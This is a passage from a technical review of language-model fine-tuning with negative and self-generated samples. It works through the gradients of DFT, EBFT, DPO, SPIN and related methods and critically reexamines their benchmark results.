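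Their method, Discriminative Fine-Tuning (DFT), treats each demonstration as the correct class among all possible texts. It adds a term to the SFT loss:

$$L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\tau\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\sum_{y'}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)^{1/\tau}\Big].$$

The temperature τ controls how the extra term weights likely and unlikely texts. Guo and colleagues tried values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and 1.0 worked best. When τ is 1.0, the sum in the extra term is the total probability of all texts, which is 1. The extra term is therefore $\log 1=0$, and the exact loss is the SFT loss.

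DFT still trains differently from SFT because it estimates the sum from a few samples. For each prompt, the initial model generates two negatives, and DFT weights each one by the ratio $w$ of its current probability to its probability when generated. A running average $u$ of these weights estimates the sum, and each negative's weight in the gradient is proportional to $w/u$. With exact averages, $u$ would be 1 and the negative term would cancel. But as training makes the sampled negatives less likely, $w$ and $u$ both fall, because the two samples miss the responses that gained the lost probability. Guo and colleagues store the logarithm of $u$ because $u$ can become extremely small.

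The average score over seven benchmarks depended heavily on how fast $u$ adapts. It was 52.45 when $u$ depended only on the latest samples, and 62.84 when each update kept 15% of the old value. In the better setting, $u$ can't fall below about 0.02, because it starts at 1 and each prompt comes up only twice in two epochs. Negatives that are already very unlikely therefore have little weight, which brings this version closer to SFT.

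In the main comparison, which used the pretrained Mistral-7B and the preferred responses from UltraFeedback, SFT scored 61.79 and DFT 62.84. DFT's gain over SFT was 0.44 points on a small Qwen model and 1.88 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In a separate test on mathematics data, DFT reached 79.15% on GSM8K, compared with 77.7% for a published SFT model.

This comparison controls for tuning better than those in the SPIN and inverse reinforcement learning papers, because Guo and colleagues searched over learning rates for the competing methods. But both DFT and their SFT run used 2 × 10⁻⁶, the highest rate in the search, so a higher rate might have suited SFT better. The negatives also carried some outside information about which answers are preferred, because the researchers generated them by telling the initial model that it was an unhelpful assistant. With an ordinary prompt, DFT scored 62.44, so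 about 0.4 points of its 1.05-point gain over SFT depended on that instruction.

SPIN averaged 57.80 here, lower than SFT. Nearly all of the difference came from IFEval, the instruction-following test, where SPIN scored 23.11 and SFT scored 49.72. On the other six tests, SPIN averaged 63.6 and SFT 63.8. Guo and colleagues note that they applied SPIN to a pretrained model, whereas the original work started after SFT. They also ran SFT first and then DPO with the same negatives, which is closer to the original order. That raised TruthfulQA to 62.22 but lowered GSM8K to 30.71, and the overall average was 58.57. The negatives in both runs came from the unhelpful-assistant prompt, so neither run is a clean replication of SPIN.

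### Matching features of generated text

Generated text can also help a model learn from demonstrations without serving as a set of negatives. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, introduce Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT), which rewards samples according to how well their features match those of reference text. A frozen copy of the pretrained model supplies the features by turning each prompt and completion into a vector $\phi(x,y)$ of internal activations. The loss is the squared distance between the average features of generated and reference completions:

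$$L_{\text{FM}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\phi(x,\hat y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\phi(x,y)\big]\Big\|^2.$$

As their accompanying post, *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), explains, the model generates $n$ completions of just eight tokens for each context, and each completion $\hat y_j$ receives the reward

$$r_j=2\,\phi(x,\hat y_j)^{\top}\phi(x,y)-\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\phi(x,\hat y_j)^{\top}\phi(x,\hat y_k).$$

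The first part rewards similarity to the reference text, and the second penalises similarity to the model's other samples. A REINFORCE update then trains the model on these rewards. The zero-mean identity removes only the part of the reward that all completions share, so the samples still affect training even when they are fully on-policy.

In the three-outcome example, if each outcome has its own feature, which is 1 for that outcome and 0 for the others, the expected reward for an outcome is twice the difference between its frequency in the data and its probability under the model. With data frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a uniform model, the rewards are about 0.33, −0.07 and −0.27. Unlike these simple features, features from a pretrained language model also represent which texts are alike. A completion that resembles the reference text can therefore earn a high reward even if its words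 are different, whereas SFT raises the probability of the exact reference tokens.

With rich enough features, EBFT's loss, like SFT's, is lowest when the model matches the distribution of the demonstrations, so EBFT is still imitation. Jelassi and colleagues combine its loss with the ordinary SFT loss. They compared EBFT with SFT and with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which in their coding experiments rewards programs that pass unit tests. Across coding and translation, EBFT matched RLVR's accuracy and beat SFT's. The coding improvements held for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On programming languages other than Python, SFT made the model worse than it was before training, while EBFT made it better.

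EBFT also achieved lower cross-entropy, the loss that SFT minimises, than SFT did on held-out demonstrations. This supports the view that SFT leaves something unlearned more directly than a benchmark score does, because held-out cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts new text from the same source. The post presents cross-entropy as a measure that EBFT does not optimise, but the combined loss includes it. The improvement is therefore evidence that feature matching helps when added to SFT, provided that the SFT baseline was well tuned.

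## The view that judged comparisons teach what demonstrations cannot

Nearly all the methods described so far aim to match the distribution that produced the demonstrations. If a demonstrator gives a good answer only a fifth of the time, a perfect imitator will do the same. Zeng and colleagues hold that judged comparisons can improve a model beyond what imitation can achieve. We can see what the judge adds by repeating the first-step calculation for DPO with two samples from the current model instead of a demonstration and a sample.

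### The first DPO step with a judge

Draw two responses $y$ and $y'$ independently from the model, and let the judge prefer $y$ with probability $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$. The judge always picks one of the two, at random if they are equally good. The win rate of a response is its average chance of beating another sample from the starting model:

$$p(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

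Write $s(y)$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. At the first step every pair has weight one half, so the expected update is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[s(y_w)-s(y_l)]$. If $y$ wins, the pair contributes $s(y)-s(y')$, and if $y'$ wins, it contributes the opposite. The average over the judge's label is therefore

$$\big(2P(y\succ y'\mid x)-1\big)\big(s(y)-s(y')\big).$$

Swapping the two samples flips the sign of both factors, so the terms with $s(y)$ and $s(y')$ contribute equally. We can keep the first and double it. Averaging over $y'$ then turns $P$ into the win rate, which gives $2\,\mathbb{E}[(2p(y\mid x)-1)\,s(y)]$. The $-1$ multiplies a plain average of $s(y)$, which is zero by the zero-mean identity. What remains is

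$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}}=2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[p(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=2\beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[p(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the REINFORCE policy gradient update with the win rate as the reward. The opponent has to stay frozen, as in Goodfellow's proof, because a model's win rate against itself is always one half.

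This signal comes from the judge's label, not from the rejected response. The average of $s$ is $2\,\mathbb{E}[p\,s]$ over winners alone and $2\,\mathbb{E}[(1-p)\,s]=-2\,\mathbb{E}[p\,s]$ over losers alone. Training only on the winners therefore gives the same expected direction as training on both, at half the size. If the judge chose at random, every win rate would be one half and both averages would be zero, however many rejected responses the model saw.

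### A model that already matches its demonstrator

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with its own adjustable score. The model and the demonstrator both give the good answer 20% of the time. The SFT gradient for the good answer's score is its frequency in the data minus its probability under the model, or $0.2-0.2=0$. Adding self-generated negatives doesn't help, since 20% of them are the good answer too.

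Now add a judge who always prefers the good answer and flips a coin between identical ones. The good answer meets a bad one 80% of the time and wins, and it meets its equal 20% of the time and wins half of those comparisons, so its win rate is 0.9. The bad answer's win rate is 0.4. The policy gradient for the good answer's score is its probability times the amount by which its win rate exceeds the average:

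$$0.2\times(0.9-0.5)=0.08,$$

before the factor of $2\beta$. The demonstrations contain good answers as well, but nothing in them marks which ones are good.

The judge sorts the model's own answers into winners and losers. Good answers make up 36% of the winners and 4% of the losers. SFT on the winners starts with a gradient of $0.36-0.20=0.16$ and would stop changing the model once it gives the good answer 36% of the time. If the developer kept drawing new pairs, having them judged and training on the winners, the share would rise to 59%, then 83%, then 97%. DPO on the first set of pairs matches SFT on the winners only in the direction of its first update. If the judge is never wrong, DPO would keep pushing the share of good answers towards 100% without any new pairs.

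Keeping the loser does reduce noise. For a single pair in this example, the winners-only update has about four times the variance of the DPO update once we scale both to the same average. This reverses the result for demonstration pairs, where the sampled negative only adds noise.

The gain depends on how often the judge prefers the good answer to the bad one. If it does so in 75% of mixed pairs, the gradient falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and if it prefers the bad answer more often than not, training makes the model worse. The model also has to produce the good answer sometimes, because the judge can't prefer a response that never appears.

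### Training only on wrong answers

In mathematics, an automatic checker can act as the judge by comparing a model's final answer with the known one. Researchers were already studying failures labelled this way in 2024, when Tajwar and colleagues argued for preference training on a model's own suboptimal responses and Setlur and colleagues used incorrect solutions to improve mathematical reasoning.

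Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested an extreme form of the idea by training models only on their wrong answers. They used 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset and sampled eight solutions per problem from the model in training. Their method lowered the probability of wrong solutions and ignored right ones. They also trained models the opposite way, raising the probability of right solutions and ignoring wrong ones, and compared both methods with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that use all the samples.

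The table shows Pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a harder competition. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME, Pass@1 | AIME, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
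| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone raised first-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as PPO did, without making the model less likely to solve a problem within 256 attempts. Training on right answers alone did make it less likely to. The AIME gap at 256 attempts, 46.7% versus 53.3%, is weak evidence because the competition has 30 problems and the gap is only two of them.

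Self-generated negatives have an effect here because the checker labels only some samples as wrong. The gradient averaged over all the model's samples is zero, so the contributions from right and wrong answers cancel. Lowering the probability of wrong answers is therefore the same, on average, as raising the probability of right ones. Zhu and colleagues write one loss as minus the probability of a right answer and the other as the probability of a wrong answer. These differ by a constant, so their gradients are identical. In the 20% example, both gradients are 0.16.

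The large differences in the table must then come from sampling and from the details of the training runs. In the 20% example, one sample in five is right and moves the good answer's score by 0.8, while four in five are wrong and move it by 0.2. The average change is the same, but it comes in rare large steps under the first procedure and frequent small ones under the second. Zhu and colleagues also divide the loss by the length of each response, clip large changes and make several updates per batch, all of which can break the exact equality.

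Their own explanation relies on problems having more than one right solution. Raising the probability of a sampled right solution lowers every alternative, including other right solutions, whereas lowering the probability of a wrong solution raises the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. They found that the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, dropped quickly when it trained on right answers only and stayed near its starting level when it trained on wrong answers only. This explanation is plausible for finite batches, but it can't apply to the exact gradients, which are the same in both cases.

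Zhu and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. They worked mainly with Qwen models, which already reason well about mathematics, and performance declined noticeably when they trained on wrong answers alone for hundreds of steps. The weighted version in the last row, which keeps a small reward for right answers, did not have this problem.

A response with a wrong final answer can still contain good reasoning. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) used failures as demonstrations, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 long solutions with incorrect answers from a public dataset of reasoning traces. The resulting model beat the standard instruction-tuned version by 31.67% on the 2024 AIME, and trailed a model trained on 19,000 correct solutions by only 5–10% across benchmarks. The failed solutions contained useful habits, such as checking a step and trying another approach. A single negative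 label for the whole response penalises these habits along with the mistake.

### Near misses

Wrong answers should be more useful as negatives when the model gives them often. Removing one that the model gives 30% of the time frees a lot of probability for better answers, while removing one that it gives 0.1% of the time changes almost nothing.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested the value of plausible errors on multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on questions with correct answers and another on questions with incorrect answers. For each new question, they subtracted each option's log-probability under the second copy from its log-probability under the first, and picked the option with the largest difference. This difference has the same form as an implicit reward with β = 1 and the copy trained on errors as the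 reference model.

On the ARC science questions, the untuned Mistral-7B scored 60.0%. SFT on all 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66.3%, and adding the copy trained on errors raised it to 81.2%. Accuracy jumped nearly 15 points when the incorrect examples increased from 64 to 128, while doubling the correct examples typically added less than one point. Replacing the copy trained on correct answers with the untuned model gave a similar curve, so most of the gain came from the incorrect examples.

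Hamdan and Yuret then varied the kind of wrong answer. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", a near miss is "salt water", one of the listed options. They also tried wrong answers to other science questions, and sentence endings from an unrelated benchmark, such as "is playing the piano". Near misses worked best, but the unrelated endings still brought the score to 70%, above SFT, even though they contain no information about scientific mistakes. Part of the benefit may therefore come from taking a ratio, whatever the wrong answers are. Dividing by a second model's probability can cancel a preference for common phrases that has nothing to do with the question.

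The results also don't carry over directly to training a model that writes its own answers. Hamdan and Yuret raised the probability of an error in a second model and subtracted it at test time, instead of lowering it in the original model. The pair of models can't easily generate text.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, used near misses as the rejected responses in DPO. These were solutions with the required format, an incorrect final answer and reasoning that a reward model rated highly. To produce them, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, giving such solutions the highest rewards. The preferred responses were correct solutions sampled from the model they wanted to improve, which had already been trained by reinforcement learning with a checker.

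The table shows average scores over five mathematics and two science benchmarks. The paper reports lower averages because it divides the sum of the seven scores by eight.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Then DPO with ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Then DPO with plausible wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

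Training on plausible errors worked better than training on ordinary ones for all three models, but it added only 0.3 to 0.6 points over stopping after reinforcement learning, far less than the 2.03% in the paper's abstract. On the 7B model, the gain came entirely from ARC, where the score rose from 85.7 to 90.4, while the average of the other six scores fell slightly. Training on ordinary wrong answers made every model worse, perhaps because reinforcement learning had already used the checker's labels on similar samples.

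Another test supports the view that the label matters. Di and colleagues removed the requirement that the generated solutions be wrong, so DPO could reject correct ones. The untuned 7B model's mathematics average was 33.3. It fell to 27.0 after training on these pairs, but rose to 34.5 when the rejected solutions were wrong.

### Weighting responses by reward

The two halves of a comparison don't have to come in pairs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, sampled eight solutions per problem from the model they wanted to train, and gave each correct one a reward of 1 and each incorrect one a reward of −0.2. For correct solutions, their loss is the SFT loss times the reward. For incorrect ones, it replaces the log-probability with the probability itself, so that a model can't lower the loss without limit by making a failure ever less likely:

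$$L_{\text{RIFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{correct}}\big[r\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{incorrect}}\big[r\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

After training on 3,000 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 37.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks, up from 22.5%. SFT on the correct samples alone reached 25.6%, and DPO reached 31.0%. For the 7B model, the corresponding scores were 48.7%, 45.8% and 40.7%.

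The incorrect solutions are unlikely to have produced these gains. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ for their method and $10^{-5}$ for SFT on correct samples, and ran the two in different software. If the training code follows the formula, the loss also gives incorrect solutions very little influence. Its gradient for an incorrect solution includes the probability of the whole response as a factor, and a 300-token solution with an average probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about $2\times10^{-14}$. Changing the penalty from −0.2 to −0.5 or −0.8 barely changed the average (37.5, 36.8 and 37.2), as expected if the penalty had little effect. A run with the penalty at zero and the same learning rate would show whether the incorrect solutions contributed to the gains.

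The DPO baseline also has a problem. It paired each sampled solution with the dataset's solution and marked the sample as preferred whenever its answer was correct. Because about two-thirds of the 1.5B model's samples were correct, many of its pairs marked a correct reference solution as the worse response.

### Preferring a weak model to a weaker one

If the information is in the label, a comparison might be useful even when neither response is worth copying. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this happens with real data. They claim that for some pairs, the preferred response is no better than what the model already produces, so SFT on it does not help, but DPO on the pair can still make the model better than either response. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses.

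The simplest test counts bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 per answer on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, closer to the number in the demonstrations. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the count to 1.1, and when both answers in each pair had three headings, it was 6.1. The comparisons determined whether the count rose or fell but didn't specify where it should stop.

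Another test used the model's own outputs as the preferred responses rather than the rejected ones. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is too small to be strong evidence alone, but reversing the labels had an effect in the same direction as in the heading experiment.

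The larger experiments started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. Geng and colleagues took every preferred response from Qwen2.5-3B and every rejected one from Qwen2.5-1.5B. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for DPO on the original Tülu 3 dataset, which used responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o. When the preferred responses came from Qwen2.5-1.5B and the rejected ones from a 0.5B model, the average still rose to 59.3, although Qwen2.5-1.5B itself scored only 45.8.

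Geng and colleagues ranked responses by model size instead of having a judge compare them individually. Size was a good substitute, since GPT-4o's judgments matched the ranking in 80.5% of pairs. Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap between paired responses grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the preferred responses were about as good as those of the model in training, better ones added little. Pan and colleagues, in contrast, found that the quality of the preferred response mattered more than the gap. Geng and colleagues' experiments also had exceptions to the pattern, since training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse.

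Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about linear classifiers. A student $\theta$ assigns probability $\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$ to label 1, and two teachers supply labels $y_c$ and $y_r$ for each input. The gradient of the log-probability of a label $y$ is $(y-\sigma(\theta\cdot x))\,x$. Subtracting the gradient for the weaker teacher's label removes the student's own prediction and leaves $(y_c-y_r)\,x$. For normally distributed inputs, the average of this is proportional to

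$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

A classifier's accuracy depends only on its angle to the true direction $\theta^*$. If the first teacher is more accurate than the second, its unit vector has a larger component along $\theta^*$, so the first vector minus the second points partly towards $\theta^*$. This holds even if both teachers are less accurate than the student.

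The difference also contains the teachers' mistakes, which limits how much the student can improve. If a student has 79.5% accuracy, its teachers have 66.7% and 59.7%, and the errors of all three are unrelated, the student's accuracy rises to at most 79.6%. Training far beyond that point lowers it towards 55%, below both teachers. When the teachers share most of their errors, more of those errors cancel, and a correlation of 0.9 between their errors raises the best accuracy to 80.4%. The theorem shows why weak pairs can help, but it does not predict gains as large as those with Tülu.

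### The Olmo 3 result

The Olmo 3 experiment mentioned earlier, from late 2025, applied this idea to a reasoning model. The developers started from a 7B model already trained with SFT on long reasoning traces. They compared further SFT on Qwen3-32B's responses with DPO that used those responses as the preferred ones and Qwen3-0.6B's as the rejected ones. The table gives the average over ten benchmarks and some individual scores, including LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

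| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 55.8 | 62.3 |
| Starting model | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| SFT on the 32B responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| DPO, 32B over 0.6B | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

SFT lowered all ten scores and DPO raised seven of them, though both used the same preferred responses. The contrast with the rejected responses must explain the difference, unless the settings of the two runs do. DPO's benefit also survived further training in a separate comparison. Reinforcement learning directly after SFT raised the average from 70.1 to 71.9, and adding DPO between the two brought the final average to 74.1. Each figure in that comparison comes from a single run.

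Both responses came from other models, so this result does not show that self-generated negatives teach a model anything. The labels were based on which model wrote each response, without a judge. The experiment is also a less pure case of delta learning than the Tülu ones, because Qwen3-32B was much better than the model in training. The developers attribute the failure of SFT to the model having already seen stronger data. Forgetting could also have contributed, since scores fell even on tests where Qwen3-32B was far ahead.

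### The Via Negativa argument

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, makes the more ambitious claim that labels for bad responses are a better kind of information than preferences or examples of good ones. The argument is philosophical, and Cheng presents no new experiments.

According to Cheng, what makes one response better than another depends on who is asking, what they know and what they want it for. These considerations interact, so no finite set of comparisons can capture them, and a model trained on preferences learns crude substitutes, such as agreeing with the user. Errors are easier to specify. A false statement about a capital city is false whoever asks, and a person can check for it without a theory of good answers. Prohibitions also accumulate, because each new one rules out some responses and restores none. After enough of them, Cheng argues, whatever remains will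 be acceptable. Cheng compares this to Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a general claim, but no number of confirming cases can prove it.

The argument is intuitively appealing because someone who can't write a proof may still be able to find the gap in one. That person's judgments can then give a model information that their demonstrations could not. Cheng also cites the success of training on wrong answers alone.

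However, that evidence doesn't support an asymmetry between good and bad. When a checker sorts responses into right and wrong, labelling one group also labels the other, and the expected gradients are identical. The checker in those experiments also needed the right answer to identify wrong ones, because it worked by comparing the two. And the training worked for a model that already solved most of the MATH problems, then deteriorated after hundreds of steps unless it also used right answers.

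The claim that errors form a finite list is also hard to defend. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer and infinitely many incorrect ones. A rule such as "do not invent citations" covers many responses, but someone still has to check each response against it, and a model has to generalise from those it has seen. Prohibitions can also conflict. A doctor's chatbot that must not alarm patients needlessly or withhold a serious risk has to weigh these two requirements against each other, which is the kind of judgement that Cheng assigns to preferences.

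Even a complete list of prohibitions would not ensure a useful answer, because an empty response breaks none of them. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback, and limits the proposal to safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

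## When the negative term fails to cancel

In demonstration pairs, the negative term averages to exactly zero under five conditions:

- The negatives come from the current model, sampled with its own probabilities.
- The developer keeps every sample, good or bad.
- A negative's weight in the gradient does not depend on what it contains.
- Training lowers the model's own log-probability of the negative, not some other score.
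- The average covers all possible samples, not a finite batch.

Practical methods break at least one of these. To see what then takes the place of zero, let the negatives come from a distribution $q$ and give each negative $y$ a weight $w(y)$. The negative term's contribution to the update is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[w(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{q(y)\,w(y)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

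This is a REINFORCE update in which each response has a penalty of $qw/\pi_\theta$. If the penalty is the same for every response, the zero-mean identity removes it. If the penalties differ, the update moves the model away from responses with above-average penalties.

With equal weights and one adjustable score per response, the SFT term changes each score by $p_{\text{data}}(y)-\pi_\theta(y)$ and the negative term changes it by $\pi_\theta(y)-q(y)$, for a total of $p_{\text{data}}(y)-q(y)$. When $q$ is the current model, this total is the SFT gradient, which shrinks as the model approaches the data. When $q$ is frozen, the total stays the same however far the model moves, so a linear loss on fixed negatives has no minimum. SPIN uses a logistic loss for this reason.

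### Stale negatives

SPIN samples its negatives from the old model $\pi_t$ and keeps them for a whole iteration. The logistic loss does have a minimum here, and we can find it by counting pairs. For two responses $a$ and $b$, the pair with $a$ as the demonstration and $b$ as the negative has probability $p_{\text{data}}(a)\,\pi_t(b)$, and the reverse pair has probability $p_{\text{data}}(b)\,\pi_t(a)$. The loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward equals the log of the ratio between these two:

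$$\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)=\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(a)}{\pi_t(a)}-\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(b)}{\pi_t(b)}.$$

The implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$. Solving for $\pi_\theta$ gives Theorem 5.4 of Chen and colleagues:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The theorem assumes that the model can represent this distribution and that training finds the exact minimum. Suppose the old model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to three responses, and these responses have frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the data.

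| β | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.48, 0.30, 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.59, 0.28, 0.13 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.92, 0.07, 0.001 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |

With β at 1, the model matches the data after one round. With β at 2, one round moves it only part of the way there. With β at 0.5, it overshoots in the first round and returns to its starting point in the second. With β at 0.1, the first round makes the third response about 150 times rarer than it is in the data, and the second round overcorrects until the model produces almost only that response.

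The general rule follows from taking logarithms. Let $e_t(y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)-\log p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)$ be the model's error on a response. Up to a constant that normalises the probabilities,

$$e_{t+1}(y)=\Big(1-\frac1\beta\Big)\,e_t(y).$$

The errors shrink only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, so repeated exact minimisation converges only when β is above 0.5.

According to the SPIN paper's appendix, β was 0.1 for the first three iterations and 5 for the last, so the multiplier was −9 and then 0.8. Chen and colleagues present the theorem as further confirmation that SPIN converges to the data, and they recommend a larger β near the end for stability. The theorem justifies that recommendation, but it does not imply that SPIN converges when β is 0.1.

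### Why SPIN does not blow up

SPIN's scores rose in every iteration despite this, probably because training stops far short of the minimum. Each iteration lasts two epochs, with a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ that drops to $10^{-7}$ for the last two iterations. If an iteration makes only a fraction $\kappa$ of the change in log-ratios that would minimise the loss, the multiplier becomes $1-\kappa/\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the model matches the data after one iteration if $\kappa$ is a tenth, and it still converges over repeated iterations for any fraction below a fifth.

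The theorem also averages over many demonstrations per prompt, while SPIN's dataset has only one. A flexible enough model could separate every demonstration from its negatives perfectly, and the loss would then have no finite minimum. In practice, a model trained briefly at a low learning rate doesn't get near that point.

Other researchers have had more trouble with SPIN. *SPACE* reran it on the pretrained Mistral-7B, which scored 37.7% on GSM8K before training. Its scores after each of the five iterations were 38.3, 32.9, 40.3, 34.9 and 34.7. A negative multiplier would produce this kind of alternation, because the model would land on opposite sides of the data in successive rounds. But the last score breaks the pattern and the ARC scores don't alternate, so this is only weak evidence of overshoot.

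*SPACE* offers another explanation, that training becomes unstable because the model's samples come to resemble the demonstrations as it improves. If a sample is identical to its demonstration, the loss on that pair is constant, so any model is optimal for it. This explanation is mistaken because identical distributions do not make the responses in each pair identical. When the distributions match, most pairs still contain different responses, and the loss has a unique minimum at the current model. The pairs with identical responses have no gradient, so they do not destabilize training.

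The *SPACE* method classifies each response separately as a demonstration or a sample, using $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$ with no β. After a single round, its optimum is the data distribution, as it is for SPIN with β at 1. Its average over ten benchmarks rose steadily from 50.2 after the first iteration to 52.4 after the fifth, while SPIN's stayed between 47.8 and 49.3. SPACE's stability may come from removing β rather than from classifying responses separately. Running SPIN with β at 1 would test this.

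In a later paper, *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, most of the same researchers propose a different remedy (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They object that SPIN rewards changes in probability relative to the old model, although generation depends on the probabilities themselves. For example, if the old model gives a demonstration a probability of 1% and a sample 10%, training could raise the demonstration to 2% and lower the sample to 5%. The demonstration would then have the higher implicit reward but still be less likely. In their experiments with SPIN, demonstrations did end up less likely than generated responses.

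T-SPIN drops the reference model and adds a second comparison, with the latest model's samples as positives and the initial model's as negatives. Its reported results are better and more stable than SPIN's. But without the reference model, the data distribution no longer minimises the loss. If the latest model already matched the data, the comparison with demonstrations would push it towards making all responses equally likely, and the comparison with the initial model would push it to exaggerate whatever had changed since the start. T-SPIN's success is therefore another sign that these methods work without reaching their theoretical optimum.

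SPIN's experiments pool negatives from the last two models, a stabiliser that is missing from the algorithm as written. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, using Gemma-2B and a variant of SPIN with a weak pull towards the base model. After three iterations, the average over six benchmarks was 47.6 with negatives from two models and 46.7 with negatives from one. Most of the gap came from GSM8K (21.2 against 18.1). Part of that gap could be noise, because the GSM8K scores also differed by 1.1 points in the first iteration, when only the base model exists and the two settings should be identical.

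Pooling dampens overshoot in theory. In a linear approximation of the recursion for models close to the data, errors at β = 0.1 grow about 2.2-fold per round with pooling and ninefold without it. The threshold for convergence is still β = 0.5.

### Does overshoot explain the gains?

Overshoot could raise benchmark scores. If the most common response in the data is also the right one, a model that gives it more often than the demonstrator did will be right more often. In the example with β at 0.5, the model gives the first response 59% of the time after one round, though that response makes up only 50% of the data.

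Some evidence fits this account. When *SPACE* tracked a SPIN run, the implicit reward of the demonstrations fell during the first iteration, meaning the model gave them less probability than it had before training. A model moving closer to the data would give them more probability on average. In the example with β at 0.1, overshooting lowers their average log-probability by 1.1. But the decline in the SPIN run could have other causes, including the model's tendency to treat similar responses alike.

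Other evidence suggests that overshoot isn't necessary for higher scores. *SPACE* scored higher than SPIN with a loss whose exact minimum does not overshoot. SPIN's gains also nearly vanished in the last iteration, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the model reaching its limit. But they had just raised β to 5, at which a log-ratio difference of 1 in the demonstration's favour cuts a pair's weight to 0.007, so the model could change only slightly. Measuring the log-probability of held-out demonstrations after each round would help. If it fell while benchmark scores rose, overshoot would be a likely cause.

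### Negatives from another model

Pan and colleagues generalise the calculation to any source of responses. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones. Their Theorem 4.3 gives the minimum of the DPO loss as

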